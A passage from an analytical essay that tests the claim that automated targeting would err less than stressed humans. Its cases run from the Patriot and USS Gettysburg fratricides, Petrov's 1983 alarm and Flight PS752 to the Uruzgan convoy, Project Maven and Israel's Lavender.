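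Hawley objects to the assumption that a person at the console is a safeguard. Operators spend long periods watching a system that is nearly always right, then have to notice a rare error immediately. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concluded that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

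The Army changed its training, and instructors began teaching crews how to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar errors still occurred, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Arkin's argument after Patriot

The Tornado's loss is mainly evidence against inferring fewer misidentifications (premise 5) from machines' lack of fear (premise 4). Patriot's computer could not panic, but its first label for the Tornado was wrong, and the crew fired before the label changed. The computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed, which supports Arkin's claim that machines need not stick to an early guess.

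The shootdowns also weaken the claim that machines combine more readings from more sources (premise 3), at least for the networks of 2003. A computer can only combine the data that reach it, and this battery's radios had not yet arrived. The F/A-18 incident weakens the argument more, because the system reported an object that was not there.

Arkin could reply that he was predicting better machines and that engineers can fix each of these faults. Narrower criteria might well have saved the Tornado, but the people writing them would have had to foresee, before the war, how the computer would classify a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. Narrower criteria might also have left the battery exposed to a missile that nobody expected Iraq to have.

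The case also gives little support to the view that human control prevents such errors, since a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The crew's acceptance of the machine's identification looks like automation bias, which later experiments have measured, although they had so little other evidence that accepting it was not obviously unreasonable. Stress may have contributed, but a calm crew following the same training would probably have fired too.

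### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe in detail.

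Several causes resemble those of 2003.

| | RAF Tornado, 2003 | Navy F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False label | Anti-radiation missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| IFF | Aircraft's transponder had failed; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Ship's IFF equipment failed repeatedly |
| Who was unaware of the fault | The Tornado's crew | The operators on watch |
| Links to other units | Radio relay through another battery | Data link down for about three hours that evening and unreliable for weeks |
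| Real threat | Iraqi missiles | Houthi cruise missiles and drones |

The strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending.

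The investigators put more blame on people than the British inquiry had. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they found the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology, but also called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on the ship. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed in which the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire.

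Neither TWZ nor Marine Corps Times explains whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles, so the case is hard to count as evidence for or against Arkin's claim. Men who had just been under attack saw what they expected to see, which fits his account of stress. But a fully automatic Gettysburg would have received the same bad data. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

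### Kuwait, 2026

At the start of March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command initially blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested another failure of a missile battery. But The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at the jets.

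An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and the airspace was full of aircraft, missiles and drones. *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech news report from Aktuálně.cz, says investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' routes and whether the two sides could communicate. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service listed all three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire in September. No investigation has been published, so it is unclear whether the pilot misread good data or acted on a false identification from someone else's radar.

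## Wrong data in 1983 and 2020: the Soviet missile alarm and Flight PS752

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate radar data, but in two other cases the data was already wrong when it reached the operator. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence operator saw an airliner in the wrong part of his display, apparently took it for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people.

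Arkin's argument is mostly about how people and machines use sensor readings. Being free of stress gives a machine no obvious advantage when the readings themselves are wrong, unless it can detect the error.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel who evaluated data in a secret bunker near Moscow from satellites designed to detect missile launches in the United States. It was a tense time. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean passenger jet, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016).

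Shortly after midnight, the warning computer classified a satellite signal as a missile launch. Within minutes it reported four more. Petrov could not fire anything himself, but he had orders to report an attack. According to DePastino, the chain above him ran from headquarters to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would approve a retaliatory strike.

The accepted explanation is that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds. According to RFE/RL, a computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections, but it failed.

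Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon* quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also said that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

The small number of missiles could be strong evidence against a real attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm alone made the probability of a real attack 50%. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the probability drops to about 2%. But an enemy might start with a handful of missiles aimed at the Soviet leaders. If one real attack in ten would begin that way, the probability is about 17%, which is still a serious risk when the attack is nuclear.

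The lack of a radar detection was at first weaker evidence against an attack than it sounds. Ordinary radar cannot detect objects beyond the horizon, so it would have missed a missile from the United States for at least the first several minutes of its flight. The repeated alarms did little to confirm the first one, since they all came from the same warning system.

### How much rests on Petrov's word

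According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Petrov's commander, Yury Votintsev, was the first to hear of his decision to call the alert a malfunction. But the familiar version of Petrov's reasoning comes largely from interviews he gave years later. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". If the feeling came first, he may have worked out some of his reasons afterwards.

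Other details rest on Petrov's memory too. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were in shock for 15 seconds. RFE/RL reports that his superiors praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork, and that he said they had also promised him a reward. Elsewhere he said they neither rewarded nor punished him.

It is also uncertain what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He thought nobody above him would have questioned the report, according to the National Security Archive. But Russia's mission to the United Nations claimed in 2006 that nuclear retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack, according to an encyclopedia entry reproduced in RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*. If Soviet commanders followed that rule in 1983, they would probably have waited for radar confirmation.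 However, the mission had an obvious interest in making the system sound safe, and leaders might not follow the rule if they thought they had minutes to live.

### Flight PS752

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. At about 02:00 on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the Americans to strike back, so it placed mobile air-defence units around Tehran, but it left the city's airspace open.

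One of these units, a Russian-made Tor-M1, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran's main airport. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, usually operated by a crew of three or four. The most detailed account from outside Iran is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a government team that used classified intelligence as well as Iran's reports. The times below come mainly from Iran. The Canadian team found no reason to doubt them, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to contact his command.

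| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:54 | Request for clearance reaches Iran's civil-military coordination centre |
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | Operator detects it and classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | Operator tries to report it; the message does not reach his command |
| 06:14:39 | Operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | Cockpit recorder picks up a sound like an explosion |
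| 06:15:09 | Operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. An Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, claimed the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Even 43 seconds is short. A cruise missile flying at the Tomahawk's published speed would cross 12 kilometres, the lower estimate of the Tor's range, in about 49 seconds.

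### A radar turned by 107 degrees

A mobile radar has to be aligned with north before it can show where an object is. According to Iran's *Factual Report* of July 2020, the crew had misaligned the radar, which added 107 degrees to every bearing on the operator's display. Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave the error as 105 degrees. Subtracting 107 degrees from the operator's readings shows how the aircraft was actually moving.

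| | On the operator's display | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the unit | 250° (west-southwest) | 143° (southeast) |
| Course | 52° (northeast) | 305° (northwest) |

An airliner leaving the airport southeast of the unit therefore seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq and heading towards Tehran, as an American cruise missile might. The operator could have read the display correctly and still mistaken the airliner for a missile.

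The error rotated the operator's map around its centre, which did not change the readings for distance, speed or climb. An airliner that has just taken off climbs steadily, which an incoming cruise missile would not normally do. So the operator may have had evidence that he had misidentified the aircraft, but nobody outside Iran knows how clearly his equipment showed altitude. The Canadian team is not entirely consistent about this. It finds in one place that a well-maintained Tor should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, and in another that the system cannot easily do so by itself.

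The aircraft's transponder was working, but the Tor may not have been able to query it. Russian IFF equipment can use different radio frequencies from civil transponders, and the Canadian team could not establish whether this unit had IFF. The Tor can also carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not said whether the operator used it.

To prevent this kind of mistake, Iran required military approval before each departure, and PS752 had received it about 20 minutes before the operator fired. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) adds that the operator broke Iranian procedure by firing without confirmation from his command. The air-defence organisation already had the information that could have corrected his display, but there is no evidence that it reached his vehicle.

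### Whether Iran's account is complete

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, while workers bulldozed the crash site. It then blamed human error. Its final report attributes a misaligned radar, a mistaken identification and a launch without permission to the operator, and also lists a failed message. The investigators treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside their remit.

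The Canadian team thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. It found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot the plane down, and it knew of nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission. But it rejected the idea that he was the sole cause, and it doubted Iran's explanation of how the radar error went unnoticed.

Iran said that the error arose when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, and that the unit then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team questioned both claims. It argued that a Tor does not usually need its direction reset after driving such a short distance under its own power, and that a crew expecting an American attack was unlikely to have left its radar off for more than an hour.

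Four other airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39, and if the radar was on, each would have appeared in the wrong place. The team concluded that the operator had very likely discussed them with his command, which should have noticed the error. The team inferred this from Iran's stated procedures, since no record of such conversations is public. Iran's version explains why he fired at none of the four, but a working link to a command that told him they were airliners would also explain it. The unit's recorders might settle the matter, but Iran has not released them.

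The failed message is just as poorly documented. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network as the cause, but the Canadian team found no evidence of jamming. An overload would presumably have affected other units too, but Iran has not reported this. The team also criticised Iran for rating the risk of misidentification near Tehran as "low" and for not warning airlines about the air-defence units beside the airport.

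Canada has a stake in the dispute, since many of the dead were Canadian and it is pursuing Iran in international proceedings. Outsiders also cannot check its classified sources. But its strongest objections depend on gaps that anyone can see in Iran's report.

### Legal proceedings in 2026

Iranian courts have convicted ten people and sentenced them to between one and ten years. In a January 2026 interview with ILNA for the sixth anniversary, *جزئیات جدید از پرونده جانباختگان پرواز PS752*, a lawyer for some of the families said that an appeal court had revised the sentences and that the case was back before the Supreme Court. Prosecutors had dropped an inquiry into senior commanders because the commanders had died. Most of the families have withdrawn their complaints and reject the process.

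Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are also pursuing two international cases. In one, they sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. Al-Monitor (2023) reports their allegation that Iran failed to take all practicable measures to prevent an "unlawful and intentional" offence. That wording is an awkward fit for a case of mistaken identity, because the operator meant to fire but, on both Iran's and Canada's accounts, did not mean to hit an airliner. Iran objected to the court hearing the case, and the four states replied in May 2025.

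The other case is before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight, and concerns the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. The council ruled in March 2025 that it could hear the case. *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by the families' association PS752 Justice, records that Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice, which paused the proceedings. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) reports that the four states answered the appeal on 27 March 2026. Both cases were then still about jurisdiction. The ICAO council has also adopted stronger rules against conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which take effect in November 2028.

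### Petrov and the Iranian operator compared

Both men were under severe stress and had wrong data. Petrov's success shows that stress does not always make people accept a false alarm, but his situation was easier in several ways. He had minutes to decide what to report, and his superiors would decide whether to retaliate. The Iranian operator had seconds and could launch a missile himself. He also had reason to fear for his life, because attackers usually try to destroy air defense units first.

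Petrov's background knowledge also gave him more reason to doubt the warning than the Iranian operator had. Petrov thought it odd that a nuclear war would begin with five missiles. An American cruise missile near Tehran seemed quite likely that night, and Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had already warned its units several times of incoming ones. Petrov could also consider that the radar had not detected any missiles, while the Iranian operator apparently had no working link to anyone who could contradict his display.

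The two cases became known for their outcomes, so they cannot show how often people catch bad data, or whether machines would catch it more often. Petrov is famous because he was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have used up part of the Soviet Union's warning time. There is no public count of the false tracks that other Iranian crews correctly ignored on 8 January.

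### What an automatic system would have done

In 1983 the computer classified the reflections as missiles, so a system that acted on its output alone would have treated the alarm as real. A system that also required confirmation from radar would not have acted, without relying on anyone's gut feeling. Programmers could also have included Petrov's rule that a real first strike would involve many more missiles, if they had thought of it and were willing to risk ignoring a small attack.

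An automatic Tor with the same misaligned heading, and instructions to fire at unidentified objects approaching from Iraq, would probably have shot down PS752 sooner than the operator did. To do better, it would have needed a way to detect that its heading was wrong. The simplest way is to check the heading at start-up against a separate compass or a landmark whose bearing the crew knows. This would very likely have exposed an error of more than 100 degrees. But the check does not require a machine to make the decision to fire, since a warning light would have helped the human operator just as much.

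A database of civil flights, another possible safeguard, could have made matters worse. If the airliner was 15 kilometres away, an error of 107 degrees meant the display showed it about 24 kilometres from its true position. A computer searching the database for a civil flight at the false position would have found none, and might have treated this as further evidence of an attack.

The computer would also have had to check why its radar showed nothing where PS752 was supposed to be. It could then have found an object at the same distance, height and speed, but on a bearing 107 degrees away. If several flights were out of place by the same angle, a misaligned radar would be by far the most likely explanation. A machine could run this comparison in well under 43 seconds, which is an advantage over a person with one screen and no working radio link. It would need live flight data, though, because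 PS752 left late and a stored timetable would have been wrong. If that data came through the same overloaded network, it might not have arrived. A receiver on the vehicle could have avoided this problem by picking up the position signals that airliners broadcast.

A much cruder device, a lock that prevented any launch until command approved it, might also have saved the aircraft. If Iran's account is right, the operator fired without the permission he needed, and the lock would have stopped him. But it would also have left the unit defenceless whenever its radio failed, so commanders expecting an attack might well have switched it off. Such a lock also does the opposite of what Arkin proposes, because it moves the decision to fire from the operator to another person.

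## Maven and Lavender: software that proposes targets to people

The Iranian operator who shot down Flight PS752 had less than a minute and apparently nobody to ask. On 21 February 2010, Americans in the Afghan province of Uruzgan mistook more than 30 civilians in a convoy for a Taliban force, even though they had several hours, live video from a Predator drone and a team of analysts watching the same video. Military officials later blamed the mistake partly on too much information. The Pentagon has since built software that sorts through such information and proposes targets, and Israel has used similar software in Gaza. Officially, a person still approves each attack in both cases.

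### The convoy in Uruzgan

The drone's crew sat at an Air Force base in Nevada. The analysts, known as screeners, worked in Florida and typed what they saw into a chat window. The crew then spoke by radio to an air controller with American special forces on the ground, whose commander had to decide whether to attack. A screener's observation passed through at least two other people before reaching the commander.

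Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on transcripts from the military inquiry, follows the reports minute by minute. At 05:34 the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners reported a "possible weapon". Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained, "Why didn't he say possible child?" When the screeners reported two children, the pilot told the air controller that there were two "possible children". At 05:41, without consulting the screeners, he added that the crew had seen the potential use of human shields.

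The crew interpreted almost everything else in the same direction.

| On the video | The crew's interpretation | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold patches on the passengers' chests | Weapons hidden under clothing | Loose clothing on a winter morning |
| People getting out to pray at dawn | Typical Taliban behaviour | Ordinary morning prayers |
| A spot on the infrared picture of a truck | A pile of guns | Anything warmer or colder than the truck |
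| An adolescent near one vehicle | Someone old enough to fight | A teenager travelling with his family |

The prayers are the clearest example of evidence that should not have changed the crew's assessment. If nine in ten Taliban groups would stop to pray at dawn, and so would nine in ten groups of other Afghan travellers, seeing a group pray leaves the odds that it is Taliban unchanged. The crew treated the prayers as confirmation. The pilot also expected the screeners' messages in the chat window to agree with what he was about to report, although the screeners were supposed to supply the observations.

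Headquarters did little to correct him. The officer on watch at Kandahar usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, had been in the job for three weeks and saw no need to wake his superiors. Meanwhile, a precautionary request for more aircraft reached the helicopter crews as a report of troops already under attack. The crews fired on the convoy and stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

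The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the drone's crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also found that command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. Four officers received reprimands, and two junior officers milder admonishments.

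*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that Air Force and Army officials saw information overload as an underlying cause of the deaths. The crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. One senior officer said that nobody would have died "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

Overload probably explains some of what happened, but the transcripts suggest that it was not the main problem. The crew read the reports of children, argued about them and watered them down. This looks more like scenario fulfilment, which supports Arkin's claim about stress. It also suggests that better detection may not prevent such mistakes. The screeners had already detected the children, and the crew could have dismissed a label on the screen as they dismissed the chat messages. A direct line from the screeners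 to the ground commander might have helped more.

### Why the Pentagon started Project Maven

Overload did occur elsewhere. Shanker and Richtel reported in 2011 that the amount of intelligence from drones and other surveillance equipment had grown by 1,600% since the September 11 attacks. Air Force analysts reviewed 1,000 hours of video a day. One 25-year-old lieutenant watched ten screens for 12 hours at a time, with up to 30 chats open, a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other.

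Six years later the work had changed little. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed defence intelligence for military operations, told an audience in Washington that analysts stared at video for 6 to 11 hours at a stretch, according to AIwire (2017). When they saw something, they usually typed it into a spreadsheet. Shanahan said they spent 80% of their time on such mundane work, as Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) reports.

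On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The memo created a small team whose first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. The team was to use computer vision, software that learns from labelled pictures to find and name objects in new ones, starting with 38 classes of objects.

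The software reached American special forces in Somalia by the end of the year. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson based on hundreds of interviews. The forces initially found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

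That seems to contradict a claim from the time, repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. Both could be true if the 80% figure accounts for objects the software missed but not for false alarms. Software that finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video may be called 80% accurate, but if it also labels 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles, 56% of its detections are wrong.

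Google supplied some of the early software but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, then built most of the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

### From an image to an approved target

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her description, with some details from Manson's reporting, gives roughly this sequence:

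1. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data. By Manson's account in Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, it now takes in about 179 feeds.
2. Computer vision highlights objects that may be of military interest, such as a vehicle shaped like a tank.
3. Analysts check the highlighted objects against other sources on a shared digital map, which also shows friendly forces.
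4. Staff discard objects that they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest and match each one to a unit and a weapon.
5. The request goes up the chain of command, and an officer approves or rejects it.
6. The unit fires, and analysts examine new images to assess the damage.

Arkin predicted the kind of sensor fusion in steps 1 to 3, and this part of his forecast has largely come true, at least in the number of sources. But the 179 feeds are not all independent. Two satellite photographs of the same shed, or an intelligence report and a database entry copied from it, can make an error look well supported.

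The system saves time mostly between the steps, where staff used to collect data, seek permission and match targets to weapons largely by hand. According to Probasco, about 20 people using it performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. But this compares an exercise with a war, and the exercise had practice targets, no real civilians and an enemy who did not try to deceive anyone.

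Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour on the battlefield, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, while a single officer making all of them would have 3.6 seconds.

American forces first relied on the system heavily in 2022, when they used it to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. They called the locations they passed on "points of interest" to avoid saying that the United States was choosing targets. Kraus says there were 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer told Manson that he had agreed with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That might mean that he was barely checking, or that earlier checks had left only easy cases. In either case, he was still in the loop by the usual definition.

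### How often Maven is right

The best-known comparison of the system with people is now old. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The snow figure is unsurprising because the software learns from examples, and half-buried vehicles in a white landscape look unlike most of its training pictures. Engineers can improve its accuracy in snow by training it on more pictures of snow. Manson says that in the first weeks of the Ukraine war, contractors retrained the software overnight on images of the Russian column outside Kyiv.

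The figures of 84% for soldiers and 60% for the software suggest that people should check the software, but the benefit depends on how they do it. Suppose that a soldier and the software make independent errors. If both examine every image, together they miss only about 6% of the tanks (16% of 40%). If the soldier looks only at objects the software has highlighted, he recognises 84% of the 60% it found, so the pair find about 50% of the tanks, fewer than either would alone. The second arrangement can still be worthwhile because the software can go through thousands of images that no soldier would have time to open.

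More recent figures are scarce and measure different things. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that long after the software was deployed in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. This rate shows how much work the reviewers had, but it cannot replace the 60% figure because it does not show how many tanks the software missed.

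In an invented example, software searches an area of 100 square kilometres that contains 50 tanks. It finds 30 of them and makes 1,000 incorrect detections. A careful analyst accepts all 30 tanks and rejects 95% of the incorrect detections, so the commander receives a list of 80 entries, of which 50 are wrong. If the analyst rejects 99% of the incorrect detections, only 10 of 40 entries are wrong. A small drop in the analyst's attention therefore makes a large difference to the list, and an analyst who has rejected several hundred objects that morning is likely to be tired. Comparing each detection with an independent source, such as an intercepted radio signal, would remove many of the remaining errors.

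### The war with Iran

The largest known use of Maven began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior American officials as saying that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) puts the total at 5,500 strikes after 11 days, and Vision of Humanity, citing US Central Command, reports more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. By then, Maven had spread to every American combatant command. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and the software reportedly also supported the capture of Venezuela's president in early 2026.

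By then, the system also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Manson says Claude speeds up the work around targets but does not find them in images. According to Air Force Times, it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Such a draft saves a lawyer time but is weak evidence that the strike is lawful. If the draft and the target proposal come from the same records, an error in those records will be in both.

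Rudaw, citing The Washington Post, reports that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. Palantir's chief technology officer, whose company sells the software, claimed that one person now does work that took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. Preparing a target file is only part of deciding whether to attack.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people always made the final decision on what to strike and when. Nobody outside the military can tell how much thought went into those decisions. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but militaries prepare many of their targets long before a war, so an officer may have spent days on a building that a missile hit in the first hour. The rate is more worrying for targets that moved or were not listed in advance, because people had to assess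 those during the fighting. Central Command has not said how many of these targets there were.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which American forces apparently believed they were attacking.

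Many people blamed AI, and a group of Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation into whether the military had used Maven. GZERO Media notes that the accusation spread without evidence that anyone had used AI to select this target. Old data is the likelier cause. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency records that did not show the school. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI played a role. Five months after the strike, the United States had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

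If CNN's sources are right, the missile probably hit the point that people had given it, and the error had to be caught before launch. A data-fusion system might have helped by comparing the old record with recent satellite images, detecting a playground and a separate entrance, and sending the file back to an analyst. If it merely copied the old record into a well-formatted target file, it would have made the error look more authoritative. There is no public evidence that it did either.

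### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which concerns individual people. The Israeli military has acknowledged Gospel and praised its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

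Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

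According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then let staff adopt the list without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch some cases in which a woman now had a militant's old phone, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male neighbour.

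If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants even by the army's own criteria. Abraham's sources said the people wrongly identified included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. They also said the army permitted killing 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, often at his home. Those deaths would not count as identification errors, because an attack on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family.

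The Israeli military rejected this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law. The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, because a database that ranks people by their links to known militants can be used as a source of leads or as a list of targets. But they disagree about whether analysts made the independent checks.

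The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. This fits what +972's sources said about permitted deaths but does not confirm the error rate or the 20 seconds. The Washington Post reported the same month that an internal Israeli review had found that language software failed to interpret Arabic slang correctly. The military told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and that an intelligence officer had to approve their recommendations. Human Rights Watch had concluded in September 2024 that the systems appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it worked from public material and could not test them.

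The estimates of 37,000 names and a 10% error rate rest largely on the testimony of a few officers. Their accounts are detailed and agree with one another, and the officers had reason to fear punishment for speaking. But nobody outside the military has seen the sample that produced the 90% accuracy figure.

### Recognising a tank and scoring a person

Lavender and Maven's image software may use similar mathematics, but recognising a tank is much easier than identifying a member of an armed group. A tank has a visible shape, and somebody can usually establish later whether the object in the picture was one, so engineers can collect thousands of reliably labelled pictures and count the software's mistakes. Membership of an armed group is a conclusion about a person's role, and intelligence officers may disagree about where it ends. One of Abraham's sources said the data used to train Lavender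 included employees of Gaza's interior security ministry whom he did not regard as militants. If such people are labelled as militants in the training data, the software will flag others like them, and a test against the same labels will count those results as correct.

The training method adds another difficulty. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli intelligence officer described a tool that started with known militants and searched the rest of the population for people who resembled them. The rest of the population includes unknown militants as well as civilians, so the software has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from.

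The evidence about a person is also less independent than it appears. Published examples of suspicious signs include changing phones often, moving house and belonging to the same chat group as a known militant. Suppose a man lives with his brother, a militant. They share an address and many contacts, belong to the same family chat group, and move together when bombing forces them out. The software may register four signs, but all four follow from the men being brothers. War also makes civilians more likely to change phones and addresses, so a score that worked reasonably well before an invasion may be less accurate during it.

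Selecting targets by score also requires a cut-off, which commanders can lower when they want more targets. The figures below are invented and describe a population of 100,000 that includes 3,000 militants.

| Lowest score that puts a person on the list | Militants listed | Civilians listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| 80 | 2,100 | 230 | 10% |
| 70 | 2,700 | 970 | 26% |

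Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 600 militants and 740 civilians, so most of the new names are wrong. An error rate measured at 80 is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at 70. Abraham's sources said that commanders kept pressing for more targets and that the threshold changed during the war. If so, the 90% accuracy found in the sample may apply to only one version of the list.

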